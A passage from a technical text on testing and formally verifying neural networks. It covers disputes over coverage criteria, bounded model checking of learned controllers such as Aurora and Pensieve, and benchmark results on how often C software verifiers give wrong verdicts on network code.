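The generator clearly finds adversarial inputs, but between 79% and 98% of its test pairs are not adversarial. It also always picks the closest image that meets the goal, and any search that pushes thousands of images across some internal boundary is likely to cross a class boundary sometimes. Separating the effect of the coverage goals from that of the search itself would require running a similar search with the same effort but without the goals, then comparing the adversarial inputs each search finds.

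The ten networks also show little sign of a relationship between coverage and vulnerability. The two with full SS coverage had adversarial shares of 9.4% and 12.0%, while the three with the lowest coverage, 87% to 89%, had shares of 5.8%, 8.8% and 11.4%. Ten networks is a small sample, but a strong relationship would probably be visible.

Sun and colleagues suggest that high coverage with few adversarial pairs indicates a robust network. The adversarial share depends heavily on the criterion, though. For their first network, it was 21.1% with VV and 6.7% with SV.

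They also tested VGG16, a large image classifier, using groups of neurons instead of single ones and a gradient-based search instead of linear programs. For 2,000 random pairs of groups, 10.5% to 14.6% of the tests were adversarial, depending on group size. One changed the network's label from "traffic light" to "lipstick". When they used SV to push neurons beyond the highest values seen in training, the share rose to 22.7%, but these images were much further from the originals. A higher share of adversarial inputs can therefore simply mean that the search allowed larger changes.

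### The dispute over neuron coverage

Much of the criticism concerns a simpler measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test switches on. SS-Cover is stricter. If a set of tests SS-covers every pair, each decision neuron has changed sign between two of the tests, so one of them switched it on. But a single input that switches on every neuron gives 100% neuron coverage and no SS coverage. For the "U" and noisy "U", neuron coverage of the nine hidden neurons in the table is 7/9, or 78%.

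Sun and colleagues themselves call neuron coverage too coarse, because a few training images can bring it to 100%. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that testers can still find unusual behavior after reaching 100%. It also argues that the stricter criteria assume a fully connected feedforward network and don't carry over to recurrent or attention-based ones. The experiments on VGG16, a convolutional network, answer only part of this objection.

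*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raises a more general problem with coverage criteria, which divide the possible inputs into many small groups and treat a group as tested once it contains a test. The paper's preliminary experiments found adversarial inputs spread throughout these groups, while natural images were very sparse. It attributes earlier successes to searches already aimed at adversarial inputs rather than to high coverage.

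In the two-pixel example, the original image and its adversarial neighbor switch on exactly the same neurons, so they fall into the same group. Testing the original marks the group as done and gives no reason to look for the neighbor.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the comparison that the generator experiments lack, though for plain neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), they added higher neuron coverage as a goal to existing attack algorithms. The resulting test sets exposed fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and favored some classes over others. This is strong evidence against maximizing neuron coverage but weaker evidence against SS-Cover, a different criterion that a test set can fail even with full neuron coverage.

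*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that coverage-guided methods were less effective than gradient-based ones at generating adversarial inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study and came to the same conclusion. A gradient-based attack is therefore the better first choice for someone who only wants an adversarial input.

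There is less evidence on the MC/DC-style criteria. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared them with other structural measures and found that many of the measures changed little with whether a test set revealed defects. To make the criteria practical for large networks, it applied them to groups of neurons (feature maps), so its results may not hold for single neurons.

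Defenders of coverage have mostly responded with new criteria. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, and reports that its measure works well with adversarial inputs. *NPC* (2022) repeats the critics' objection that nobody knows how the older criteria relate to how a network reaches its decisions. Coarse criteria can miss parts of that process, and very fine ones need a huge number of inputs. *NPC* proposes a criterion that follows the paths of neurons that contribute to a decision.

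Better criteria of this kind would still face the objection in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024). Neurons respond to features that the network learned in training, so a test set that covers them all may resemble the training set and share its gaps. If the training photos contain no stop signs in snow, the network may have no neuron for snow, and full coverage won't reveal the gap. The paper also cites experiments that found no significant correlation between existing coverage measures and robustness to attacks.

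Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, review a newer criterion, from 2023, based on how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. They object that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower the coverage and the order of the tests can change it. The older covering methods have both properties when they count every pair of images in a set, since an extra image can only add pairs. However, covering a pair of neurons gives little evidence about whether the network's answer is right.

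## Checking networks that act over many time steps

A controller runs its network repeatedly, and each output changes the next input. If the network opens a valve, for example, the water that flows in changes the next water level it receives. The bound k counts time steps here, so raising it extends the check to later steps of a run that may never end. A classifier computes one answer and stops, so raising k adds nothing once it covers all the classifier's loops.

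In a C harness, the call to `network` is inside an outer loop that runs k times. The model checker must still unwind the loops inside `network` completely at every step.

Let xᵢ be the state at step i, N the network and aᵢ its output, or action. E(xᵢ, aᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) is true if the environment can respond to that action by moving to xᵢ₊₁, and bad(xᵢ, aᵢ) is true if step i violates the property. The formula is the conjunction of these lines:

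I(x₁)
a₁ = N(x₁), a₂ = N(x₂), …, aₖ = N(xₖ)
E(x₁, a₁, x₂), …, E(xₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, xₖ)
bad(x₁, a₁) ∨ … ∨ bad(xₖ, aₖ)

The formula is the usual one for bound k, with each transition split into a copy of the network and a response from the environment. All copies have the same weights. If the environment can respond in several ways, the solver may pick any of them.

### A tank that overflows on the second step

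Suppose a one-neuron controller fills a water tank to level 6, and the tank overflows above 8. The controller adds u = ReLU(6 − r) units of water, where r is the sensor reading. The sensor is one step late, so if h is the current level, the next level and reading are

h′ = h + u,  r′ = h.

Each decision looks safe on its own. For any reading r between 0 and 8, adding u = ReLU(6 − r) to the level shown gives the larger of 6 and r, so it never causes an overflow. A verifier that checks only the network would prove this immediately.

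Now let the tank start at rest with a level between 3 and 5. The formula for two steps is

To check a network that acts over many time steps, a bounded model checker copies the network's constraints once for each step and solves all the copies together. For example, suppose a controller takes a reading r of the state h and adds u = ReLU(6 − r) to the state at each step. The state starts between 3 and 5 and must never exceed 8, but the second reading is one step out of date, so r₂ equals h₁ instead of h₂. To look for a violation within two steps, the checker searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints:

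3 ≤ h₁ ≤ 5, r₁ = h₁
u₁ = ReLU(6 − r₁), h₂ = h₁ + u₁, r₂ = h₁
u₂ = ReLU(6 − r₂), h₃ = h₂ + u₂
h₁ > 8 ∨ h₂ > 8 ∨ h₃ > 8

One solution starts at h₁ = 3, where the controller adds 3 at each step and the state reaches h₃ = 9.

The first step always brings the level to 6. But the sensor still shows h₁, so the second step adds the same amount again and h₃ = 12 − h₁. This is above 8 whenever h₁ is below 4. If h₁ is 3, the levels are 3, 6 and 9.

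### Adversarial starts and adversarial sequences

In the tank example, the solver's counterexample is a starting state. An adversarial image corresponds more closely to a sequence of observations, each within γ of the true value, that together lead the controller into a bad state.

Suppose the tank starts at 4.5 and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.5. With correct readings, the levels are 4.5, 6 and 7.5. A single reading that is 0.5 too low raises the final level to 8 at most. If the first two readings are 0.5 too low, the controller adds 2 units twice and the level reaches 8.5. A test that disturbs one reading at a time would miss this, but the solver has a separate unknown for each reading, so it can combine errors.

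### Learned controllers in computer networks

The main applications are to networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Custard and Aurora control how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Pensieve chooses the quality of each four-second chunk of a video, and DeepRM decides which waiting job a computing cluster runs next. These networks suit verification because they are small (Aurora has 48 neurons) and their inputs have a clear meaning, such as packet loss or download time.

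In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) presented what they call the first formal verification framework for systems driven by deep reinforcement learning. They used k = 2, which allows two states and one transition. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that these early checks amount to verifying a single run of the network. Their tool, whiRL, makes k copies of the network and passes them to the network verifier Marabou. It therefore applies bounded model checking to a mathematical description of the network rather than its code.

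whiRL can look for violations but can prove a property only for runs of limited length. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. The table lists the main results of all three papers.

| Study | Property | k | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazak and colleagues | DeepRM schedules or waits correctly (four cases) | 2 | Seconds | Three fail |
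| Kazak and colleagues | Pensieve picks the right quality in clear-cut conditions (two cases) | 2 | 100 minutes each | Both fail |
| Kazak and colleagues | Custard never gets stuck at one rate | 2 | 1 minute | No counterexample |
| Eliyahu and colleagues | Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions | 2 | Seconds | Fails |
| Eliyahu and colleagues | Aurora lowers its rate at once under heavy loss | 1 | Seconds | Fails |
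| Eliyahu and colleagues | Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss | 1–8 | Seconds to hours | No counterexample |
| Eliyahu and colleagues | Pensieve eventually leaves the lowest quality when downloads are fast | 2–8 | Seconds to an hour | Fails |
| Amir and colleagues | Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss | 5 | 4.5 hours | Proof for all runs |
| Amir and colleagues | Pensieve lowers the quality when downloads are slow | 1 | 20 minutes | Proof under extra assumptions |

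whiRL found a failure in Pensieve that matters because it persists over a sequence of decisions. One chunk at low quality is harmless, but in the counterexamples Pensieve requests the lowest quality for every chunk it chooses throughout an entire video of 12 to 36 seconds, despite fast downloads.

Amir and colleagues proved that when the queue contains identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks running the second job above waiting, even if the cluster has no free resources. The network's earlier failures on a full cluster were therefore not rare exceptions.

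These results apply to modified versions of Custard and Aurora. Marabou could not handle the tanh neurons in the original networks, so the researchers replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the networks. The retrained versions earned similar rewards, but a proof about them does not apply to the originals.

Two results about Aurora conflict. whiRL found a loop at k = 2 in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions, but Amir and colleagues report a proof, also at k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate. The proof may concern a weaker property, that Aurora eventually changes its rate, for which whiRL had found no counterexample up to k = 10. Their talk slides list the two properties separately. But the formal statement in their paper requires an increase, so the two papers may instead have used differently trained networks.

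### How the formula grows

A formula with k copies of an n-neuron network contains k × n neurons. If every neuron is an undecided ReLU, the number of on/off combinations rises from 2ⁿ to 2^(kn). For Aurora, that is 2⁴⁸ for one step and 2³⁸⁴ for eight.

Solving time also rises steeply with the number of steps, k. To check that Aurora eventually lowers its rate, whiRL took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. At k = 9 and 10, it hit the 24-hour limit.

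Overlap between consecutive inputs makes the problem somewhat smaller. Aurora receives its last ten observations, each with three numbers, and at every step a new observation replaces the oldest. Eight unrelated inputs would contain 240 unknown numbers, but eight consecutive ones contain only 30 + 7 × 3 = 51. The formula still needs a copy of every neuron for each step.

### When the environment model is wrong

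If E allows transitions that cannot happen in reality, proofs remain valid but counterexamples may be false. The tank's real sensor is only late, but a model that lets its readings be wrong by 3 would allow a reading of 2 at level 5. In that model, the controller would then add 4 units and cause an overflow that could not happen in the real tank.

If E leaves out transitions that do happen, the proofs can be false. For example, if E left out the sensor delay, the model tank would fill to 6 and stay there, and the checker would prove it safe from a starting level of 3, even though the real tank overflows from that level.

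Pensieve's inputs include past download times and speeds, whose product should equal the size of each chunk. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Kazak and colleagues could not encode this relation directly. For each property, they instead ran 160 queries, each with fixed download times and a realistic range of speeds. This was enough to find counterexamples, but it could not have proved a property for all download times.

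The later proof for Pensieve is also narrower than its description. Amir and colleagues assume download times of 4 to 15 seconds per chunk, in steps of 0.1 seconds. Their formal property requires only that Pensieve not choose the highest quality, which is weaker than requiring it to lower the quality.

Replaying a counterexample in a simulator or the real system can show that it is false. At each step, the action should match the network's output, and the next state should be one the environment can produce. A false proof provides nothing to replay, so recorded runs of the real system are worth checking against the environment model E. If E rules out a recorded transition, it is too narrow.

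### From "safe for k steps" to "safe"

If every run ends within k steps, as when the network processes a short video, a proof of safety for k steps covers the whole run. Proving safety for runs that never end requires k-induction or an invariant.

Suppose the tank starts at a level between 4 and 5, and the sensor readings are correct but one step late. Then k-induction can prove at k = 4 that the level never exceeds 8. At k = 3, the inductive step still has a counterexample, which starts with level 1 and reading 6 and gives the levels 1, 1, 6 and 11. At k = 4, it has none, because the level is at least 6 after two steps from any starting state. The fourth decision uses that level as its reading and adds no water, so if the first four levels are at most 8, the fifth is too.

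The Aurora proof has a similar form. At k = 5, Amir and colleagues showed that Aurora cannot go through five consecutive states of heavy loss and low delay without lowering its rate. This result covers runs of every length, including the bounds of 9 and 10 at which whiRL timed out.

To find violations of "eventually" properties, whiRL looks for a loop of states in which nothing good happens. But a run can also violate such a property by continuing forever without repeating a state. Eliyahu and colleagues note that bounded model checking cannot detect these violations, so finding no loop at any bound would still not prove the property.

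Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, set out what each method can establish:

| Method | "Always safe" | "Eventually good" |
|---|---|---|
| Checking runs of k steps | Can refute | Can prove |
| Searching for a loop | Neither | Can refute |
| Finding an invariant | Can prove | Can refute |

None of these methods is certain to reach an answer. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable in general for runs of unlimited length, so no algorithm can settle every case. For a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable if the network and environment are piecewise linear.

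A failed property can lead to a useful weaker one. Since Aurora does not always lower its rate at once under heavy loss, Amir and colleagues used a binary search to find how heavy the loss must be before Aurora always does. Each search took seconds. They repeated it on several versions of Aurora that had earned similar rewards in training and found that the versions behaved differently. In some, the threshold depended on how much the loss varied, and in others on its absolute level.

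### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps memory between steps, so its outputs at different steps can depend on each other even without an environment. The checker includes this memory in the state, and the formula again contains one copy of the network per step.

A small example from Hosseini and colleagues has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory z that starts at 0:

z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z)

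Interval analysis puts the first inner ReLU between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. The upper limit for z therefore rises by 1 at each step, and after three steps the analysis can no longer show that z ≤ 2. But the second ReLU is always at least as large as the first, so z stays at 0. An exact encoding keeps this relation between the ReLUs. The condition z = 0 is also an invariant, which proves the property for any number of steps.

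### Recent work on longer runs

Newer tools try to check more time steps by combining bounds with case splits. They start with a bound on the next state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to compute this bound by treating the network and the environment as a single function.

Repeating this with a separate interval for each variable loses precision. If the tank starts at a level between 4 and 5, the computed intervals are 5 to 7 after one step and 6 to 9 after two. The true level is exactly 6 after one step and between 7 and 8 after two, so the intervals include an overflow that cannot happen.

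*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that tracks relations across time steps when simple intervals are too loose, and splits the problem where necessary. On 12 control benchmarks with 10 to 50 steps, it proved six of the eight properties that hold. It took 79 seconds on a 50-step problem with a wheeled vehicle, while two older tools based on mixed-integer programming took 66 minutes and 4.5 hours. CLIPPER could not settle a 50-step quadrotor problem or a 40-step spacecraft docking problem. Its proofs apply to a discrete-time model of the physics, and only up to the last step checked.

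Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, extend the range of inputs instead of the number of steps. Their tool, diffRL, places two copies of a network side by side and checks that

|N(x) − N(x + s)| ≤ d

for every input x in the operating range and every small disturbance s. They criticize whiRL and similar tools for checking behavior only around fixed inputs. This fits the Pensieve queries better than the Aurora ones, which allow any amount of loss above a threshold. diffRL's robustness check covers far more starting points than a check around one input, but it compares single decisions. In the tank, where two small sensor errors together cause an overflow, the controller would pass such a check with d = 0.5.

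## How far to trust a software verifier's verdict on network code

The proofs and counterexamples in the previous sections are only as reliable as the verifiers that produced them, and verifiers have bugs. Measuring how often they are wrong about network code requires programs with known correct verdicts. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) provides 607 such programs. Manino and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to 912 programs, called it NeuroCodeBench 2.0, and ran eight verifiers on it.

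### Where the correct verdicts come from

Each program has one property to check. The property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be wrong about half the time. The smallest programs call a single mathematical function, and the largest contains a network with about 170,000 parameters.

| Category | Safe | Unsafe | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
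| Mathematical functions | 42 | 16 | Exhaustive testing |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | Exhaustive testing |
| Single layers | 43 | 43 | Construction |
| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | Construction |
| Networks built from SAT formulas | 48 | 48 | Construction |
| Networks approximating a polynomial | 48 | 48 | Exhaustive testing |
| Networks with limited slope | 54 | 54 | Construction |
| Probability density networks | 22 | 13 | Replayed counterexamples |
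| Reinforcement learning networks | 103 | 193 | Replayed counterexamples |

The polynomial networks have a single 32-bit input, so Manino and colleagues could calculate each network's error at every floating-point number from −2 to 3. They then wrote six properties per network, three with an error limit below the network's true maximum error and three with a limit above it.

In other categories, the answer follows from the network's design. A Hopfield network repairs a pattern of signs. In the versions used here, raising an input never lowers an output, so the outputs at the lowest and highest permitted inputs are the limits for all the others. In a network whose slope is at most 1, the output cannot change by more than the distance the input moves, so the output at the center of a region limits the output everywhere in it.

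For the unsafe versions of the limited-slope networks, the researchers tried ten million random inputs and set limits based on the highest output they saw. As printed, the loosest limit equals that output, so the property fails only if some untested input produces a higher one. Such an input very likely exists, but the tests don't prove it.

The last two categories come from VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers. A replayed counterexample proves that a program is unsafe, but the 125 "safe" labels rely on tools that use real arithmetic, so rounding could make some of those labels wrong. This hardly affects the results, because CBMC was the only tool to reach any verdict in these categories, and all 80 of its verdicts matched the labels.

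### Turning a formula into a network

The SAT category adapts the translation from the NP-completeness proof so that the verdict is known in advance. Take the four clauses from the first section:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b)

No assignment satisfies all of them. Each clause becomes a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false:

n₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b)
n₂ = ReLU(a − b)
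n₃ = ReLU(b − a)
n₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network's first output is y₁ = 1 − (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄), which is 1 only if every clause is true. For a = b = 1, the first three neurons output 0 and the fourth outputs 1, so y₁ = 0. Without the fourth clause, the same input correctly gives y₁ = 1.

The inputs may be any numbers from 0 to 1, however, and a = b = 0.5 sets all four neurons to 0. That gives y₁ = 1 for a formula that cannot be satisfied. A second output excludes such inputs:

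y₂ = a − ReLU(2a − 1) + b − ReLU(2b − 1)

The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) equals a when a is at most 0.5 and 1 − a when a is larger, so it is 0 only when a is 0 or 1. When a = b = 0.5, y₂ is 1. The program asserts that y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 never hold together. The assertion holds with all four clauses but fails at a = b = 1 with only the first three.

(The 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues used a different test for inputs of 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues point out that every number from 0 to 1 passes it.)

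To generate larger unsatisfiable formulas, the researchers start from a contradiction such as b ∧ ¬b and repeatedly replace a clause c with the two clauses c ∨ z and c ∨ ¬z. Splitting both b and ¬b on a produces the four clauses above. To generate a satisfiable formula, they first choose an assignment, then add only random clauses that it satisfies. The largest formulas have 144 variables and 864 clauses.

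### What eight verifiers answered

Manino and colleagues used the versions and settings that the tools' developers had submitted to SV-COMP 2024. Each run could use 15 minutes of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores.

| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
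| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

The average tool gave a correct verdict on about 11% of the programs and a wrong one on about 3%. The 3% is low mainly because the tools rarely reached a verdict. Of the 1,018 verdicts they gave, 225 (22%) were wrong.

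The two bounded model checkers, CBMC and ESBMC, produced two thirds of the correct verdicts. CBMC got more than twice as many right as ESBMC, but a quarter of its verdicts were false alarms, while ESBMC made no mistakes. Some of CBMC's 305 correct "unsafe" verdicts may also be right by accident. The study scores verdicts against the labels, and since CBMC raised false alarms on 27% of the safe programs, it probably reported some impossible counterexamples for unsafe programs too.

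Overall, 29% of the "unsafe" verdicts were wrong, compared with 4% of the "safe" ones. Wrong "unsafe" verdicts are less of a problem because a user can replay the counterexample to check it. All ten wrong "safe" verdicts came from PeSCo, on the networks built from SAT formulas.

The next table gives correct verdicts by category, with wrong ones in parentheses.

| Category | Programs | CBMC | ESBMC | Other six tools combined |
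|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 | 150 (21) |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 (33) | 27 | 64 (40) |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 (33) | 25 | 29 (33) |
| Limited slope | 108 | 55 | 16 | 14 |
| SAT formulas | 96 | 41 (24) | 16 | 1 (10) |
| Polynomial | 96 | 45 | 6 | 0 |
| Hopfield | 80 | 36 (24) | 0 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

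ESBMC solved 62% of the programs that contain only a function or a layer, but just 38 of the 711 that contain a complete network. The six other tools together solved 17 of those. CBMC solved 257, with 48 false alarms.

### Why the tools were wrong

Many of the false alarms involve math.h, C's math library. The C99 standard does not specify how accurately functions such as `tanhf` must round their results, so verifiers have to approximate them. CBMC often lets a call return any floating-point number, sometimes limited to a sensible range such as −1 to 1 for cosine.

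One harness in *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, the benchmark's online documentation, asserts that `tanhf(x)` is at most 1. If a checker allows the result to be any value, it can use 2 and report a violation that no real run could produce. This kind of approximation doesn't cause false proofs, because the permitted values always include the true result.

The SAT networks contain only ReLUs, so CBMC's 24 false alarms on them need another explanation. When Manino and colleagues ran the programs on the inputs CBMC had reported, the outputs satisfied the property. CBMC's false counterexamples often contained zeros or NaN values, but the researchers did not look for the underlying bug.

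Almost all wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread more evenly over the 15 minutes. A very fast verdict on a complicated network is therefore worth checking, although verifiers also finish quickly on easy programs.

### Giving the verifiers the missing library

One remedy is to add C code for the mathematical functions to each program. Manino and colleagues tried two libraries: MUSL, which allows small rounding errors, and CORE-MATH, which aims for correct rounding and uses formally verified algorithms. The table shows correct and wrong verdicts for all 912 programs, 180 of which call the math library.

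| Tool | No library code | MUSL | CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

MUSL removed 96 of CBMC's 121 false alarms, but CBMC also lost 17 correct verdicts. It removed nearly all of Pinaka's false alarms without losing any correct verdicts. According to the paper's abstract, the libraries brought no visible improvement, which is fair for the number of programs solved but understates their effect on these two verifiers.

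ESBMC already uses parts of MUSL internally, so the extra code mostly gave it more to analyze. It also raised three alarms that replays showed to be false. PeSCo became more dangerous to rely on because it produced 27 wrong proofs instead of 10.

### How large a network ESBMC can handle

Manino and colleagues examined the effect of network size using ESBMC, the most successful tool that gave no wrong verdicts. It solved all 12 SAT networks with five variables, but only 4 of the 12 with eight variables and none of the larger ones. Five true/false variables have only 32 assignments, few enough to check by hand, but the solver has to treat each input as a 32-bit number between 0 and 1 and account for the rounding in every operation.

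The largest five-variable network has 322 parameters, and the vowel classifier has 329. So the vowel classifier, though it looks small, is close to the size at which ESBMC starts to fail on these floating-point networks within 15 minutes.

Unsafe programs were easier to solve, since one counterexample is enough. Among the limited-slope networks, ESBMC solved only unsafe programs once the layers were wider than four neurons. On SAT networks with more than about 6,000 parameters, its memory use dropped instead of rising. Manino and colleagues think that ESBMC ran out of time there while still translating the program into a formula. A faster solver alone would not help with those networks.

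### Nine years of ESBMC

The researchers also ran ESBMC's competition versions from 2018 to 2026 on the same programs.

| Version | Correct | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

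The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC have the most correct verdicts in the table but are by far the worst tools in it. The 2022 version declared 584 programs safe, and 40% of those verdicts were wrong. The cause was a bug in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction that nobody noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. K-induction is mathematically sound, but a verifier that implements it incorrectly can still give wrong verdicts.

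These figures are also relevant to the vowel and iris experiments that Sena and colleagues ran with ESBMC between 2019 and 2021. Those experiments used fixed-point arithmetic and their own models of the activation functions, so the floating-point errors may not carry over. The MATLAB replays support the adversarial images, but no replay can confirm the 94 "safe" verdicts in the 2021 paper, so those checks are worth repeating with a current version of ESBMC.

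### What the first benchmark changed

In their 2023 evaluation, Manino and colleagues gave six verifiers the same 15 minutes but only two cores and 6 GB of memory. All six had a high ratio of wrong to correct verdicts. The benchmark then became part of SV-COMP 2024.

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the competition's training phase, in which developers see their results on the public tasks and can fix their tools before the final run. According to Manino and colleagues, developers informally confirmed fixing many errors in response to the benchmark.

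ESBMC's 2024 version also made no mistakes on the 305 programs added later in version 2.0 of the collection, which suggests that the repairs improved it more generally, not just on the programs already published. CBMC's 2024 version still raised 121 false alarms on the larger collection.

The benchmark also needed repairs, because it contained errors that can make a correct verifier look wrong. Two programs had constants with a missing exponent, which left no permitted inputs, and one of them was labeled "unsafe" even though its assertion could never fail. Two others had a reversed inequality. In a Hopfield program labeled "safe", the output approached the required value of 1 but did not reach it for every input.

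### SV-COMP 2026

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 entered SV-COMP in 2026. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* (2026) places the network programs in a category for floating-point code, which has 1,400 scored tasks. Of these, 429 are unsafe, fewer than the 462 unsafe programs in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, so the category can't contain the whole benchmark under its original labels.

In SV-COMP, a correct proof earns 2 points and a correct violation earns 1, while a false alarm loses 16 and a wrong proof loses 32. In the SV-COMP (2026) results for this category, ESBMC came first with 1,009 of 2,371 possible points, ahead of CPAchecker (824) and UAutomizer (757). Pinaka scored −351 and CBMC −785. If all of CBMC's errors were false alarms, it raised at least 50. No development team supported CBMC in this edition, so its score may not reflect what its developers could achieve.

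ESBMC's lead is weak evidence of how well it verifies network code. When Manino and colleagues ran the 2026 version themselves, on slower processors, it solved 114 of the 912 programs, which would be worth 173 points. So most of ESBMC's score probably comes from other floating-point code.

In many categories, a tool must support a "safe" verdict with a correctness witness, a file of evidence that a second program checks. Beyer and Strejček list no such witnesses for floating-point programs. For those programs, a tool earns points for a "safe" verdict if it matches the label, regardless of how the tool reached it.

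### Two reservations about the study

All of the study's authors help develop ESBMC, the tool with the best record. They didn't change it for the study, and they published its results from bad years as well as good ones. But the ESBMC group knew these programs before its competitors did, so ESBMC's zero errors against CBMC's 121 is not a neutral comparison. Bias is a less likely explanation for the low number of networks solved, since ESBMC also solved few.

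The settings also affect the results, because developers had tuned them for SV-COMP, where most programs are not networks. A user who knows a network's loop lengths could set the bound directly. They could also allow more than 15 minutes or choose another solver, and the choice of solver made a large difference in the ablation study. An experienced user could probably solve more problems than these results suggest, especially with fixed-point networks, which the benchmark does not include.

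### Checks for a user

**Running the program on each reported counterexample would expose false alarms.** These made up 215 of the 225 wrong verdicts. The check requires a tool that reports the input. CBMC and ESBMC print a full trace, but Pinaka provided none that the researchers could inspect. The run should use the deployed program's math library and check for NaN.

**A planted violation tests the verifier.** When an always-false assertion fails, that shows only that some run reaches it. A violation in a small corner of the region is a harder test. In the two-pixel harness with γ = 0.02, the score difference y[0] − y[1] falls to 0.04 at (0.88, 0.12). The assertion `y[0] - y[1] > 0.05f` must therefore fail, but only for about 0.4% of the region. A tool that calls it safe cannot be trusted with the original property. *SoundnessBench* uses the same idea on a larger scale, and its hidden counterexamples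 revealed bugs in leading network verifiers.

A single planted violation may not be enough to test a verifier. ESBMC's 2022 version wrongly declared about half of the unsafe programs safe, so a handful of varied tests would probably have exposed the problem. The 2021 version made this mistake on only 7% of them, and a few tests could easily have missed it.

**A verdict is more trustworthy if a second verifier that works differently agrees with it.** PeSCo and CPAchecker produced many of the same error messages, and the 2023 evaluation ran PeSCo with CPAchecker's program file, so agreement between these two is weak evidence. CBMC and Pinaka each raised 33 false alarms on the mathematical functions, which suggests a shared weakness. For a complete network, the second tool will often give no answer. Rerunning the first tool with a different solver or with the library code supplied is then a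 weaker substitute, but a changed verdict still reveals a problem.

It helps to read the verifier's log and record its version. UAutomizer, for instance, reports when it has approximated `tanhf`. Newer versions are not always better. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved more programs than its predecessor but brought back ten wrong proofs, so an important "safe" verdict is worth rechecking with more than one release.

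## Choosing between bounded model checking, network verifiers and attacks

Software verifiers solve few complete networks, so network verifiers and gradient-based attacks such as PGD are also worth considering for finding an adversarial input. Neither analyzes code. A network verifier reads the weights from a file, usually in ONNX format, and tries to prove that no input in the region is misclassified.

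| | Gradient attack | Network verifier | Bounded model checking of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the check | The network's answers to single inputs | The network as a mathematical function | The program, including its arithmetic |
| Can find adversarial inputs | Yes, often within seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Can prove that none exist | No | Yes, apart from rounding errors | Yes, for the program as encoded |
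| Can find memory and overflow faults | No | No | Yes |
| Practical size | Any network that runs | Up to 138 million parameters for some properties | Usually a few hundred parameters |

### Bound propagation and branch and bound on one ReLU

Most leading network verifiers first compute a lower bound on the margin by which the correct class outscores every other class across a region of inputs. If that bound is above zero, the region contains no adversarial inputs.

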